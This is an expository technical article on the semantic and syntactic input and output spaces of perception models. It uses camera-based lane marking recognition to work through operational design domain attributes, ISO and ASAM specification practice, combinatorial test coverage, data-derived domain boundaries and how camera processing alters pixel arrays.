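# Semantic and syntactic input and output spaces of perception models, with camera-based lane marking recognition as the example

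## Two descriptions of what a perception model receives and returns

A perception model is the software in a vehicle or robot that turns sensor data into information about the surroundings, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, whether a parking space is free, or where the edge of a lane is. Engineers can describe the inputs and outputs of such a model in two ways. The semantic description gives their meaning in words that a driver or a road engineer would understand. The syntactic description gives their form as data, including the size of the arrays and the values their numbers can take. Anyone who has to show that a car is safe has to deal with both, because the model processes only numbers but safety depends on what happens on the road.

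Lane marking recognition is finding painted lane lines in camera images and reporting their position and type. It is a convenient example because paint on asphalt is among the simplest objects a car's camera records, yet the difficulties still arise.

### One frame in words and in numbers

Described in words, an example frame from a camera behind a windscreen shows a country road at dusk, shortly after rain. The wet surface reflects the headlights of an oncoming car. A dashed white line, worn in places, separates the two lanes, and the road bends gently to the left.

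The same frame is also a grid of 1280 columns and 720 rows. Each of its 921,600 pixels holds three integers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, which makes 2,764,800 integers in all. A pixel of wet asphalt might hold (41, 44, 52), a pixel of worn paint (78, 80, 85), and a pixel in the headlights' reflection (231, 214, 180). Nothing in the array labels the second pixel as paint, and a program that looked for the brightest pale streak would pick the reflection instead.

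On the output side the order is reversed, and the numbers come first. Suppose the model returns the list 1.80, 0, 0.0005, 2 for the line on the left. To make sense of it one needs the model's documentation. There, the first three numbers are the coefficients of a curve,

y = c₀ + c₁z + c₂z²,

where z is the distance ahead and y the distance to the left of the camera, both in metres. The fourth number is a code for the type of line, and 2 stands for dashed. So the list means that a dashed lane boundary starts 1.8 m to the left, runs parallel to the car at first, and lies 2.0 m to the left at a point 20 m ahead. A developer who took positive y to mean "right" would read the same list as a boundary on the wrong side of the car. A check of the data format would pass in both cases.

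The four terms for these descriptions use "space" in its mathematical sense of a set of all possibilities. The frame and its output are each one member of such a set.

| Term | Meaning | In the example frame |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic input space | The set of situations a model may face, in concepts people use, such as road type, marking, light and weather | A wet country road at dusk with a worn dashed line |
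| Syntactic input space | The set of data arrays the model can receive, in terms of format, size, value range and measurable signal properties | 720 × 1280 × 3 integers from 0 to 255 |
| Semantic output space | The set of statements about the road that the model's outputs stand for, such as the type and position of a lane boundary | A dashed boundary 1.8 m to the left |
| Syntactic output space | The set of number arrays the model can return, such as a pixel mask or a list of curve coefficients | The list 1.80, 0, 0.0005, 2 |

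A pixel mask, the other kind of output in the last row, is a grid with one number per image pixel, usually a score for how likely that pixel is to show paint.

### The network, the camera and the car

Modern lane marking recognition generally relies on a trained neural network. A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, with many adjustable values called weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums (such as replacing negative ones with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. Training needs example images in which people have marked the right answer. A training program compares the network's output with that answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network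 is a function from one array to another.

No programmer writes down what a lane line is at any point in this process. In older, hand-written software, a reviewer could find a rule about the width or brightness of a stripe and compare it with the regulations for road paint, but a network contains no such rule to read. Burton and Herd (2023) explain in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that an image contains only pixel values, and that the idea of a pedestrian emerges only on another level, which one cannot easily deduce from those values. The same is true of a lane line, so the people who specify and test the model have to supply the semantic description.

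In the car, the model's output goes to other software. A warning system uses it to alert a driver who drifts out of the lane, a lane-keeping system steers by it, and a more automated car combines it with maps and other sensors to locate itself on the road. These functions often have no access to the image, so if the model reports a boundary in the wrong place, the lane-keeping system steers by the misplaced boundary.

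How wrong is too wrong depends on the car and the camera, so it helps to fix some values. The example camera delivers 1280 × 720 pixels in three colour channels, with 8 bits per value, 30 times a second. That is about 83 million integers every second, and at 100 km/h the car travels 0.93 m from one frame to the next. The camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and sits level, 1.4 m above a flat road, on the centre line of a car 1.9 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide. (Real roads slope and real cars pitch when they brake, so this is the easy case.)

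A car in the middle of this lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side. In the frame above, the left boundary is 1.8 m from the camera, so the car is 5 cm to the right of the middle. If the model places a boundary 0.8 m from its true position and the steering follows it, a wheel can end up on the line. At 20 m ahead, one pixel corresponds to 2 cm across the road, so an error of 0.8 m is 40 pixels, or about 3% of the image width, which looks small in purely numerical terms. The road from 20 m to the horizon also takes up only 70 of the image's 720 rows.

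Engineers design a driving function such as lane keeping for a limited set of stated conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sets requirements for describing these conditions as a hierarchy of static and dynamic attributes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the standard mainly for levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, at which the car drives itself within limits, but the same format can be used for a lane-keeping assistant. The French transport directorate DGITM (2022) quotes a plainer definition from other guidance, in which the ODD defines where a system is meant to operate (roadway types and speeds) and when (day or night, limits on weather).

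For the example car, the ODD might include motorways and country roads with painted lines, by day, at night and in rain, but exclude snow-covered roads. The ODD and the semantic input space overlap but are not quite the same. When snow begins to cover the lines, the car has left its ODD, but the camera still delivers 30 frames a second and the model still returns a list of numbers for each frame.

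### Where the terms are in use

The terms are used in road vehicle safety, where two older standards cover different sources of hazard. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a software bug or a failed chip. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. Two of its concepts matter for lane markings. A functional insufficiency, such as a tendency to mistake bright streaks for paint, is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can lead to a hazard without any fault. A triggering condition, such as headlights on a wet road, is a condition of the scene or its use that sets off hazardous behaviour without any fault.

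ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which requires less consensus than a full International Standard. The free preview lists a clause on refining the "input space definition". None of the preview's headings mentions an output space, though one concerns "AI output insufficiencies".

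Richard Hawkins of the University of York wrote a free guide for BSI, the British standards body, on applying ISO/PAS 8800. According to the guide, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), developers must refine the input space definition enough to start the AI safety lifecycle. If the system meets its safety requirements in only part of that space, they must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. Their test cases must also verify the requirements within the specified input space. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving the safety requirements from input space definitions, among other things. If the definition omits dusk, there may therefore be no requirement or test that covers it.

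Hawkins divides the input space into two parts in an example of a camera-based system for recognising traffic signs. The semantic input space sets the scope of the environment in which the vehicle must operate safely, and Hawkins describes it with an ODD structured according to ISO 34503. The syntactic input space covers the format and relevant characteristics of the sensor data, such as image size and resolution. Neither part is complete at the start, because developers add detail to the ODD as they learn which environmental features affect the system's output, and the syntactic part depends on decisions about the vehicle's design, especially the choice of sensor.

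In Hawkins's design, a pre-processing step between the camera and the network evens out light levels, removes noise and resizes images. It may also reject an image, for instance because it is too dark or too noisy, or because the sensor has dead pixels. The network can therefore receive a narrower range of images than the camera can deliver, so a syntactic description has to specify whether it applies to the camera's output or the network's input. In the lane example, the 1280 × 720 array is assumed to reach the network unchanged.

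Hawkins applies "semantic" and "syntactic" only to inputs, but the sign example has two levels at the output too. A safety requirement limits the error in a sign's position in metres, whereas the usual score for the network measures how far two boxes overlap in the image. Hawkins notes that developers have to show that the score they choose ensures that the position error stays within the limit. Another standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Data communication between sensors and data fusion unit* (2023), comes close to describing outputs semantically. It specifies the interface between a car's sensors and the unit that merges their data, in what it calls a "modular and semantic representation". Speaking of semantic and syntactic output spaces extends Hawkins's distinction to outputs. This seems a small step, and a necessary one for lane markings, given the effect that a wrong plus or minus sign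 in y can have.

### Earlier forms of the distinction

The idea is older than ISO/PAS 8800. In 2015 Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues, in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*, warned of a growing "semantic gap", because automated driving involves tasks that people define only partly in explicit terms. The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified in terms that can be checked. Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, applied the term to machine learning and concluded that developers must translate a concept such as "pedestrian" from the level of the whole system into something meaningful for the model. Tommaso Dreossi, Somesh Jha and Sanjit Seshia, writing about testing in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018),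 contrasted changes to scene features, such as a car's position, with changes to single pixels.

These usages do not fully match. The semantic gap lies between intention and specification, so even a specification written entirely in words can have one. For example, "Stay between the lines" is semantic but does not specify what to do at roadworks, where old white lines and temporary yellow ones cross. Burton and Herd call the numerical input or feature space the syntactic level and the concepts to be learned the semantic level, while Hawkins applies both terms to the input.

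The official vocabulary may still change. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since 10 February 2026, and a series of full International Standards under the number 8800 is to follow. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms for the whole series. ISO received the proposal for it on 3 March 2026 and registered the project on 7 October. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements, entered the work programme the same day. On 2 June 2026, ISO began work on a report about applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases and on a second report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Part 1 would be the natural place to settle whether the input space has two parts and whether the output space does. Until then, a project team does best to define the terms in its own safety documents.

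### What one description leaves out

An analyst who has only the semantic description can list wet roads, dusk and worn paint, and ask what the car would do in each combination. But the list doesn't show that an 8-bit value cannot exceed 255. If the exposure is long enough for both the paint and the reflection beside it to reach that limit, they have identical values in the array, and no network can tell them apart from those pixels alone.

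A second analyst has only the syntactic description and can confirm that every array in a test set has the right size and range of values. This check would pass even if every array came from a dry road at noon. What does a safety analysis miss if it uses only one of the two descriptions, and how much of that can the other supply?

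## Specifying the semantic input space: street scenes with lane markings

Working through the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is a safer way to specify the semantic input space than listing a few conditions that come to mind, such as wet roads, dusk and worn paint. The analyst keeps every ODD condition that can change how a lane marking looks or what it means, then adds any that the ODD omits. Each attribute on the resulting list needs a set of values or a range. The team can then strike out combinations of values that cannot occur.

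### From the ODD to a list of attributes

ISO 34503 sorts the conditions of an ODD into three groups. Scenery covers elements that stay in one place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are things that move, including the car itself. Each group branches into finer attributes, and lane markings sit under scenery, then drivable area, then lane specification. An ODD that includes an attribute without further detail must also include everything beneath it. An ODD that simply includes "lane marking" therefore includes roads with no marking, because the four values under that heading are clear, blurred, temporary and "no lane marking".

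Many of these attributes do not describe the paint, but an attribute stays on the list if it can change the light that reaches the camera from the line or what the line means to a driver. Air temperature and mobile network coverage can be removed. Rain, road surface, curvature and light stay, and so does traffic, since a lorry can hide a line. Region stays because it can change what a line means. A yellow line marks a temporary lane in Germany and separates opposing traffic in the United States, so identical pixels can require different behaviour.

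Recordings from real cars help with this choice. *OpenLKA* (2025) describes a case from lane-keeping systems on the market in which heavy rain and surface water weakened line detection so much that a car strayed more than 1.0 m to the right, while the example car has only 0.8 m to spare. In another case, the right-hand line ended where the road widened and the car veered abruptly to the right, so the list also needs an entry for lines that end.

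Which conditions to include in the semantic input space also depends on the sensor. *Cyclops* (2026) reports on a lane detection network that reached 96.5% accuracy on camera images in bright conditions and 71.2% in near darkness. When trained on the strength of laser reflections instead, the same network stayed between 93.3% and 96.1% in all lighting. A team with only a camera therefore has to include the light level, which a team with a laser scanner might leave out.

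An attribute that seems harmless in one car may matter in another. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) compares what production lane-keeping systems show the driver. Across all systems, the display showed "not detected" in about 30% of seconds when something covered the markings, compared with 20% when the markings were clear. Fading and low contrast made little difference to the display overall, though Honda's showed "not detected" more often on low-contrast markings. However, the systems' internal confidence was low in 8% of seconds on clear markings, 13% on faded ones and 18% on low-contrast ones. A team that looked only at the display might have wrongly removed wear from its list of attributes.

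The next step is to extend ISO's list of attributes. Its four values for lane markings do not separate solid lines from dashed ones, which is the difference a driver most needs to know. They also overlap, since a temporary line can be clear or blurred. ISO allows users to add attributes if they justify the additions, avoid conflicts with the existing attributes, and place the new ones correctly in the hierarchy. Whoever specifies the attributes must also provide an objective measurement for each one.

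Traffic law is a good guide to which types of marking need separate entries. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, pointed out that driving datasets define their classes inconsistently, and worked from the German road traffic regulations instead. They grouped objects by what the law requires of a driver towards them, which produced 39 categories. They then split some categories because a collision with some objects would be more harmful or more likely, or because objects that the law treats alike look different, such as trees and walls.

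The method of Mori and colleagues can also be applied to road markings, which they did not break down. Solid and dashed lines need separate entries because different traffic rules apply to them. A solid line beside a dashed one also needs its own entry, since drivers may cross the pair from only one side. A row of raised studs can mean the same as painted dashes, but it looks different in a camera image.

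Some entries are things that can look like painted markings, such as tar seams, shadows and the traces of removed lines. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes simulated scenes with shadows of varying brightness and angle, and with reflections of white and yellow street lamps, because lane markings have the same two colours. Checking the entries against published lists can reveal omissions. For example, the list in *CleanMAP* (2025), which concerns map updates, includes sandstorms and debris on the line, which someone working in a rainy country might overlook.

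A dirty lens does not fit naturally into the three groups because it is not part of the street. ISO covers aspects of the vehicle in an annex and calls them "operational design conditions". For a camera-based model, the lens still belongs on the list because dirt on it affects every frame.

For the example car, the list might look like this. The ranges are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each one.

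| Attribute | Values or range | Place in the ISO 34503 structure |
|---|---|---|
| Marking type | Solid, dashed, double solid, solid beside dashed | Scenery, added under lane marking |
| Status and colour | Permanent white, permanent yellow, temporary yellow | Scenery, partly present as "temporary" |
| Line width | 0.10 to 0.30 m | Scenery, added |
| Wear | Over 90%, 50–90% or under 50% of the paint left | Scenery, added in place of "blurred" |
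| Reflectivity at night | Light returned to the driver, in millicandelas per square metre per lux | Scenery, added |
| Removed lines still visible | None, beside the valid line, crossing it | Scenery, added |
| Tar seams | None, along the lane, across it | Scenery, added under surface |
| Surface condition | Dry, wet, standing water | Scenery, surface |
| Curve radius | Over 1,000 m, 300–1,000 m, under 300 m | Scenery, geometry |
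| Light | Bright day, overcast day, twilight, night with street lamps, night without | Environmental conditions, illumination |
| Shadows | None, along the lane, across it | Environmental conditions, added |
| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snowfall | Environmental conditions, weather and particulates |
| Line hidden by traffic | 0 to 100% of its visible length | Dynamic elements, added |
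| Lens | Clean, water drops, dirt | Outside the three groups |

### Conditions that nobody listed

No such list is ever complete, so the definition needs a rule for anything the list omits. ASAM, the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems, maintains OpenODD, a format for writing ODDs that both people and programs can read. ASAM (2025) released the first full version in April of that year. It works with tables, plain structured text files and a language that engineers also use for test scenarios.

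In an earlier concept paper for the format, ASAM distinguished between restrictive and permissive definitions. Attributes that a definition does not mention lie outside the ODD if the definition is restrictive and inside it if the definition is permissive.

Suppose the team for the example car includes permanent white lines but forgets temporary yellow ones. In restrictive mode, roadworks with yellow lines fall outside the ODD, and the system has to hand over to the driver or bring the car to a safe stop. In permissive mode, the same oversight puts the yellow lines inside the ODD, so the manufacturer has declared that the car can follow them, although perhaps nobody has trained or tested it to do so. In both cases the yellow lines belong to the semantic input space, just as snow-covered roads do. The restrictive mode protects people only if the car detects the roadworks, which requires monitoring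 during operation.

The problem is worse if the underlying list has no entry for colour. ASAM quotes guidance from a British scenario project that a condition missing from the list is clearly outside a restrictive ODD, but that its status is unclear in a permissive one. ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the overall default, though Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* that OpenODD can apply either mode to single attributes.

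The restrictive default seems right for lane markings, but applying it strictly can produce an ODD that few real roads would satisfy. For example, if the list includes tar seams and the ODD definition does not mention them, a car leaves its ODD at every tar seam.

Numeric attributes need explicit limits in either mode. In ASAM's example, a permissive definition is based on a list that includes lanes under 2 m wide. The resulting ODD would include a 1.5 m lane, which is too narrow for the example's 1.9 m wide car.

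Programs can check some of this. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) expresses the ISO 34503 structure as code in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Its template is restrictive and accepts lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 m, so it would reject the example car's 3.5 m lane until someone changed the range. The template has four yes/no fields for lane markings, one for each of ISO's values. The program can check that "blurred" is set to yes or no, but not whether the person who set it meant worn paint or an out-of-focus camera.

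ASAM makes a similar distinction for completeness. The list of attributes can never be exhaustive, but a definition must place every listed attribute either inside or outside the ODD. Software can enforce this requirement, but how complete the list is depends on people who know roads and cameras.

### Counting the combinations

The list grows quickly once the values combine. Seven of the attributes in the table are enough to show it: five light levels, five weather types, four marking types, and three values each of wear, surface condition, curvature and lens state. That makes

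5 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 8,100

combinations. With just a yes or no each for tar seams, removed lines and shadows, the number rises to 64,800.

Excluding impossible combinations shrinks the input space only slightly. Ruling out heavy rain on a dry road removes 540 (5 light levels × 4 marking types × 3 levels of wear × 3 curvatures × 3 lens states) of the 8,100 combinations, leaving 7,560. Light rain on a dry road must stay in the space, because the first drops of a shower fall on dry asphalt. Even the heavy-rain rule has exceptions, since the road under a wide bridge can stay dry in a downpour. Each exclusion should have a written reason, so that a reviewer can check whether the combination is impossible or only rare.

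Engineers often reduce such a grid by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. The full grid of 8,100 combinations contains 287 pairs, such as "fog and worn paint" or "night without street lamps and a dirty lens", and a single scene covers 21 of them. Light and weather have the most values, five each, and a scene can show only one of their 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, so covering all pairs takes at least 25 scenes. By the same reasoning, covering every triple takes at least 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 scenes, one for each combination of light, weather and marking type. The real minimum may be somewhat higher, because the scenes must also cover the combinations that involve other attributes.

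Using 25 scenes instead of 8,100 can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. Light, surface condition and wear can combine in 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 ways. Each scene covers one of these combinations, so 25 scenes leave out at least 20, possibly including a wet road at twilight with worn paint.

Such failures are plausible. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* describes sun glare that makes white and dashed lines especially hard to recognise and gets worse when the road is still wet from rain. This effect involves light, marking type and surface together. A set that covers all combinations of three values would include it, but would still miss some combinations of four. Light, weather, marking type and wear have 300 such combinations, and 100 scenes can contain at most 100 of them.

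Even a test of all 8,100 combinations would treat each one as a single scene, although scenes within a combination can differ. In wet twilight scenes, for example, a headlight's reflection may lie beside the lane marking or directly on top of it. The grid also has no time dimension, so it cannot represent the moment when a car leaves a dark tunnel. And it gives a foggy night on a sharp bend with a dirty lens the same weight as a dry noon on a straight road. The number of images for each combination has to be decided during data collection and testing.

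### Definitions derived from recorded data

Experts draw up a grid of this kind, and they may forget things or set the limits in the wrong place. Another approach is to define the ODD from data recorded during operation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this developed at the German Aerospace Center.

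The method starts with recorded conditions that count as inside the ODD. Each is a point whose coordinates are measured parameters, for instance light in lux and rainfall in millimetres per hour, scaled to comparable ranges. After removing near-duplicates, the program keeps the points as anchors. Around each anchor it places a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the affinity to anchor i is

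αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ [(d₁/w₁)² + (d₂/w₂)² + …]),

where d₁ is the difference between x and the anchor in the first parameter, and w₁ is the width of the kernel in that parameter. At a distance of one width in a single parameter, the affinity is 0.61. The program then combines the affinities to all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition one width from each of two anchors gets 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85, so several nearby anchors support a condition more strongly than one does.

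The program also derives the kernel widths from the data. It measures the typical gap between neighbouring anchors and allows kernels a few times that wide where anchors are close together. Isolated anchors get much narrower kernels, so a single unusual recording does not extend the ODD very far.

A condition belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. The program uses recorded conditions that it held back earlier to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share, such as 10%, of future conditions of the same kind. If the team also has records of conditions that must stay outside the ODD, the program shrinks the kernels responsible until the affinity at each of those records is below a fixed limit.

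Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The true ODDs were already known, so they could check the results. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, with a million test conditions for each. At every threshold, more than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the ODD. However, at the threshold for a 10% exclusion limit, it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the ODD for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The recordings did not cover large parts of the known ODD, and the method does not extrapolate to regions without data.

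Another test excluded a dangerous region, in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The kernel method was compared with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the anchors. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points in the excluded region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had the region's records as counterexamples. An ODD written as a table of separate ranges has the same problem as the hull. The table describes a box, which also has no dents or holes, so it includes every bad combination within those ranges that the author does not explicitly exclude.

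Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. The derived ODD covers conditions for which data are plentiful, and these are not necessarily safe. A dangerous condition that appears in the recordings stays in the ODD unless someone marks it. Conversely, the recordings of Honda's system in *Silence Is Not Assurance* contain no wet roads, so an ODD derived from them would exclude wet roads simply for lack of data.

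Choosing the threshold also takes care when there are many parameters. In an artificial test with five parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points that should have been outside. With thresholds set from held-out data, the method rejected at least 93.6% of outside points in each of the three test shapes, including the five-parameter one. The lane marking list has fourteen attributes, and some of them are not quantities, so it is hard to define a distance between, for example, a dashed line and a solid one.

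The method works on measured parameters, so someone must first choose what to measure. If nobody recorded tar seams, two roads that differ only in their tar seams get the same affinity. Christensen and colleagues intend the method to support expert work. For lane markings, experts should surely list the parameters first, and the recordings can then show which combinations occur and which ones nobody has driven through yet.

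### How the list goes wrong, and how to notice

A team can use the model's errors to find factors missing from the specification. It can group test images that have identical attribute values, such as dry road, bright day, dashed line and new paint. If the model is right on most images in a group but badly wrong on a few, the specification is missing a factor. Comparing those few images may reveal that they all show the striped shadow of a guard rail.

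Developers can search for gaps in the specification before they have a model. For farm machinery, Felske and colleagues describe the same use case as both an ODD and a set of scenarios, and check the two against each other until they agree. For the example car, a road maintenance engineer who has not seen the attribute list could write ten short scenes from memory. Any detail in these scenes without a matching attribute, such as chalk marks from a survey crew, is a candidate for the list.

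Words cause trouble of a different sort. Two people who label images may both understand "worn" and still mean different things, one of them thinking of thin paint and the other of missing pieces. To find out, the team can give both of them the same 200 images. Suppose each labels half of the images "worn", and they agree on 150. That is 75%, but two people who used the labels at random would already agree on about 50%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

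(0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. At 0.5, any statement about the model's performance on worn lines depends heavily on who labelled the images. Reference photographs and a definition such as "less than 90% of the paint left" help. The team must then repeat the comparison to see whether agreement has improved.

The hardest cases are boundaries that sound precise but are difficult to measure. ASAM requires every condition to be either inside or outside the ODD, but definitions of conditions such as "heavy rain" differ. The British specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), suggests 7.6 to 50 mm per hour. In an example in ASAM's concept paper, heavy rain begins above 5 mm per hour if the drops are larger than 1 mm. Rain of 6 mm per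 hour with drops that large is therefore moderate under PAS 1883 and heavy under ASAM's example.

Rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires anyone who states a rainfall limit to state the time and area over which it is averaged. An hourly average from a weather station 10 km away is a poor measure of a cloudburst in front of the windscreen. For snowfall, the specification relies on human judgement of visibility and defines heavy snow as visibility under 0.5 km.

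Light has a similar problem. Khastgir defines day as more than 2,000 lux and night as less than 1 lux, with low ambient light in between. Street lamps usually put more than 1 lux on the road, so illuminance alone would place a lit street at midnight in the same band as twilight. The specification lists artificial light separately, and a team has to record both the illuminance and the artificial light.

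Boundaries in time are also unclear. ISO gives the example of an ODD that allows up to two minutes of heavy rain. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) observe that ISO 34503 uses the term "ODD border" without directly defining it. They add that SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, allows a system to run briefly outside its ODD after a sudden change, such as when something obscures the lane lines. A team still has to decide how many seconds count as brief, and at 100 km/h the example car travels about 28 m every second.

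One way to test the written definition is to give it to a colleague with a recording from the car's own instruments and ask whether the car was inside its ODD at a given moment. For heavy rain, the colleague probably won't be able to tell, because the example car has a camera but no rain gauge. The team could then look for a boundary that the camera can measure, such as the difference in brightness between the line and the asphalt next to it.

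## Specifying the syntactic input space: arrays of integers

The contrast between a lane marking and the asphalt beside it in the image depends on the camera as well as the road. A specification of the syntactic input space therefore has to describe how each step from the lens to the network affects the pixel values.

### From light to numbers

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists five main parts of a camera: the lens, the body, a colour filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor (ISP), which turns the sensor's measurements into a picture. The lens and the mounting determine which piece of road each pixel shows. A calibration record stores their values.

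The sensor collects light for a set exposure time. At 100 km/h, the example car covers 28 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure, which smears the ends of the dashes. Many sensors also read out their rows one after another. If the readout takes 20 milliseconds, the car moves 56 cm between the first row and the last. A time stamp is therefore ambiguous until someone defines which moment it refers to, such as the start of the exposure or the arrival of the frame at the computer.

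Each sensor pixel measures only one colour, because the filter in front of it lets through only red, green or blue light. *RawVLA* (2026), a paper about camera processing for robots, describes the raw measurement as a single-channel mosaic. If the example camera's sensor has as many pixels as its image, it measures 921,600 values per frame. The ISP estimates the other 1,843,200 values, two thirds of the array, from neighbouring pixels.

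This colour reconstruction, or demosaicing, is usually the first of several steps. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists white balance, colour correction, tone mapping, noise reduction, sharpening and gamma correction after it. Engineers designed this sequence to make pictures look good to people, and it can lose information.

Tone processing matters most for faint lines. Suppose a 14-bit sensor, with values from 0 to 16,383, measures 300 for dark asphalt and 380 for worn paint. The ISP has to fit this range into 256 levels. Linear scaling maps the asphalt to 5 and the paint to 6. A typical curve that brightens dark areas (raising each value, as a fraction of the maximum, to the power 1/2.2) maps them to 41 and 46. Both results have 8 bits per value, so the specification has to include the curve.

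Some cameras then compress the picture. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between training and deployment software, notes that many hardware decoders use a colour format called NV12, which needs 12 bits per pixel instead of 24. NV12 keeps the brightness of every pixel but shares colour values among neighbouring pixels, so a thin yellow line on grey asphalt can lose some of its colour. Converting the picture back to red, green and blue does not fully restore the original numbers.

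Many systems also crop and resize the image, though the example car does not. Suppose someone crops 10 rows from the top and forgets to update the calibration. A point on the road 20 m ahead, which is 70 rows below the horizon, will then seem to be 60 rows below it. Software that converts pixels to metres will place the point 1,000 × 1.4 / 60 = 23.3 m ahead, and will place a boundary 2.0 m to the left at that point 2.3 m to the left.

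The last step is normalisation, which rescales the integers to a range that suits the network, often 0 to 1. In the example car, this step is treated as part of the model, so the model's inputs are still integers.

| Step | What to write down | Decision that fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and mounting | Focal length, image centre, distortion, height, angles | Choice of lens and bracket |
| Exposure and readout | Limits on exposure time and gain, readout time, meaning of the time stamp | Choice of sensor, exposure control |
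| Colour reconstruction | Filter pattern, method, white balance | ISP settings |
| Tone processing | Bits before and after, tone curve, noise reduction, sharpening | ISP settings and software version |
| Compression | Format, quality level, decoder and its version | Capacity of the car's data network |
| Cropping and resizing | Rows and columns kept, new size, routine, library and version | Computing power in the car |
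| Input to the network | Dimensions and their order, channel order, number type, value range, scaling | The way the team trained the network |

Some values change from frame to frame and have to be kept with the image. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) uses the ISO value (the camera's light sensitivity setting) in an image's metadata as a stand-in for the noise level. If a recording lacks this value, it is hard to judge later whether a grainy night image was normal.

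### The number of possible frames

For the example car, the format fits on one line: 720 × 1280 × 3 integers from 0 to 255, with the channels in the order red, green, blue. The number of frames that satisfy it is

256^2,764,800 = 2^22,118,400 ≈ 10^6,658,302,

a number with about 6.66 million digits. If a billion cars each recorded 30 frames a second for a century, they would produce about 10^20 frames.

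Almost all possible frames look like the noise on an untuned television. In a frame of random values, neighbouring values differ by 85 levels on average, whereas on asphalt they differ by only a few. A rule could require each value to differ from its left-hand neighbour in the same channel by at most 10. That would leave at most 21 choices instead of 256 for nearly every value, so fewer than one frame in 10^3,000,000 would satisfy the rule.

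However, the number of frames that pass still has millions of digits, and nearly all of them show cloudy smears with no road in them. The rule also rejects good pictures of roads, because pixel values can jump by 100 levels from one pixel to the next at the edge of fresh paint. Tightening the rule would exclude more lane markings, and loosening it would let in more noise. Other rules of this kind have the same problem, because a road is a pattern across thousands of pixels that no simple limit on values or differences can describe.

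*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that a detailed specification at the pixel level is impossible because the combinations are practically infinite. It recommends describing the driving conditions in words and letting varied recordings supply the finer detail. The syntactic description is still needed for the narrower purpose of ensuring that the numbers the model receives in the car mean the same as they did during training.

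### Same scene, different array

Swapped colour channels are one example of a mismatch. Some image libraries order the channels red, green, blue, and others blue, green, red. Swapping them hardly changes white paint or wet asphalt, where a pixel might go from (41, 44, 52) to (52, 44, 41). But the yellow of a temporary line, say (210, 170, 50), becomes a light blue. A team that tested only on white lines might not discover the error until the car reached roadworks. A related error can arise when software converts a network for a particular chip. *AIPC* (2026) warns that the conversion may automatically change the order of the array's dimensions, so that the original preprocessing no longer works.

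The effect of resizing is easier to measure. For *SysNoise*, researchers trained more than 20 networks, most of them for images, each with one fixed set of software, and then tested them with other software. The test software included four image decoders and eleven resizing routines from two libraries. The object detector Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 out of 100 with the original software. Other resizing routines lowered its score by 1.1 points on average and 3.2 at worst, while other decoders hardly lowered it.

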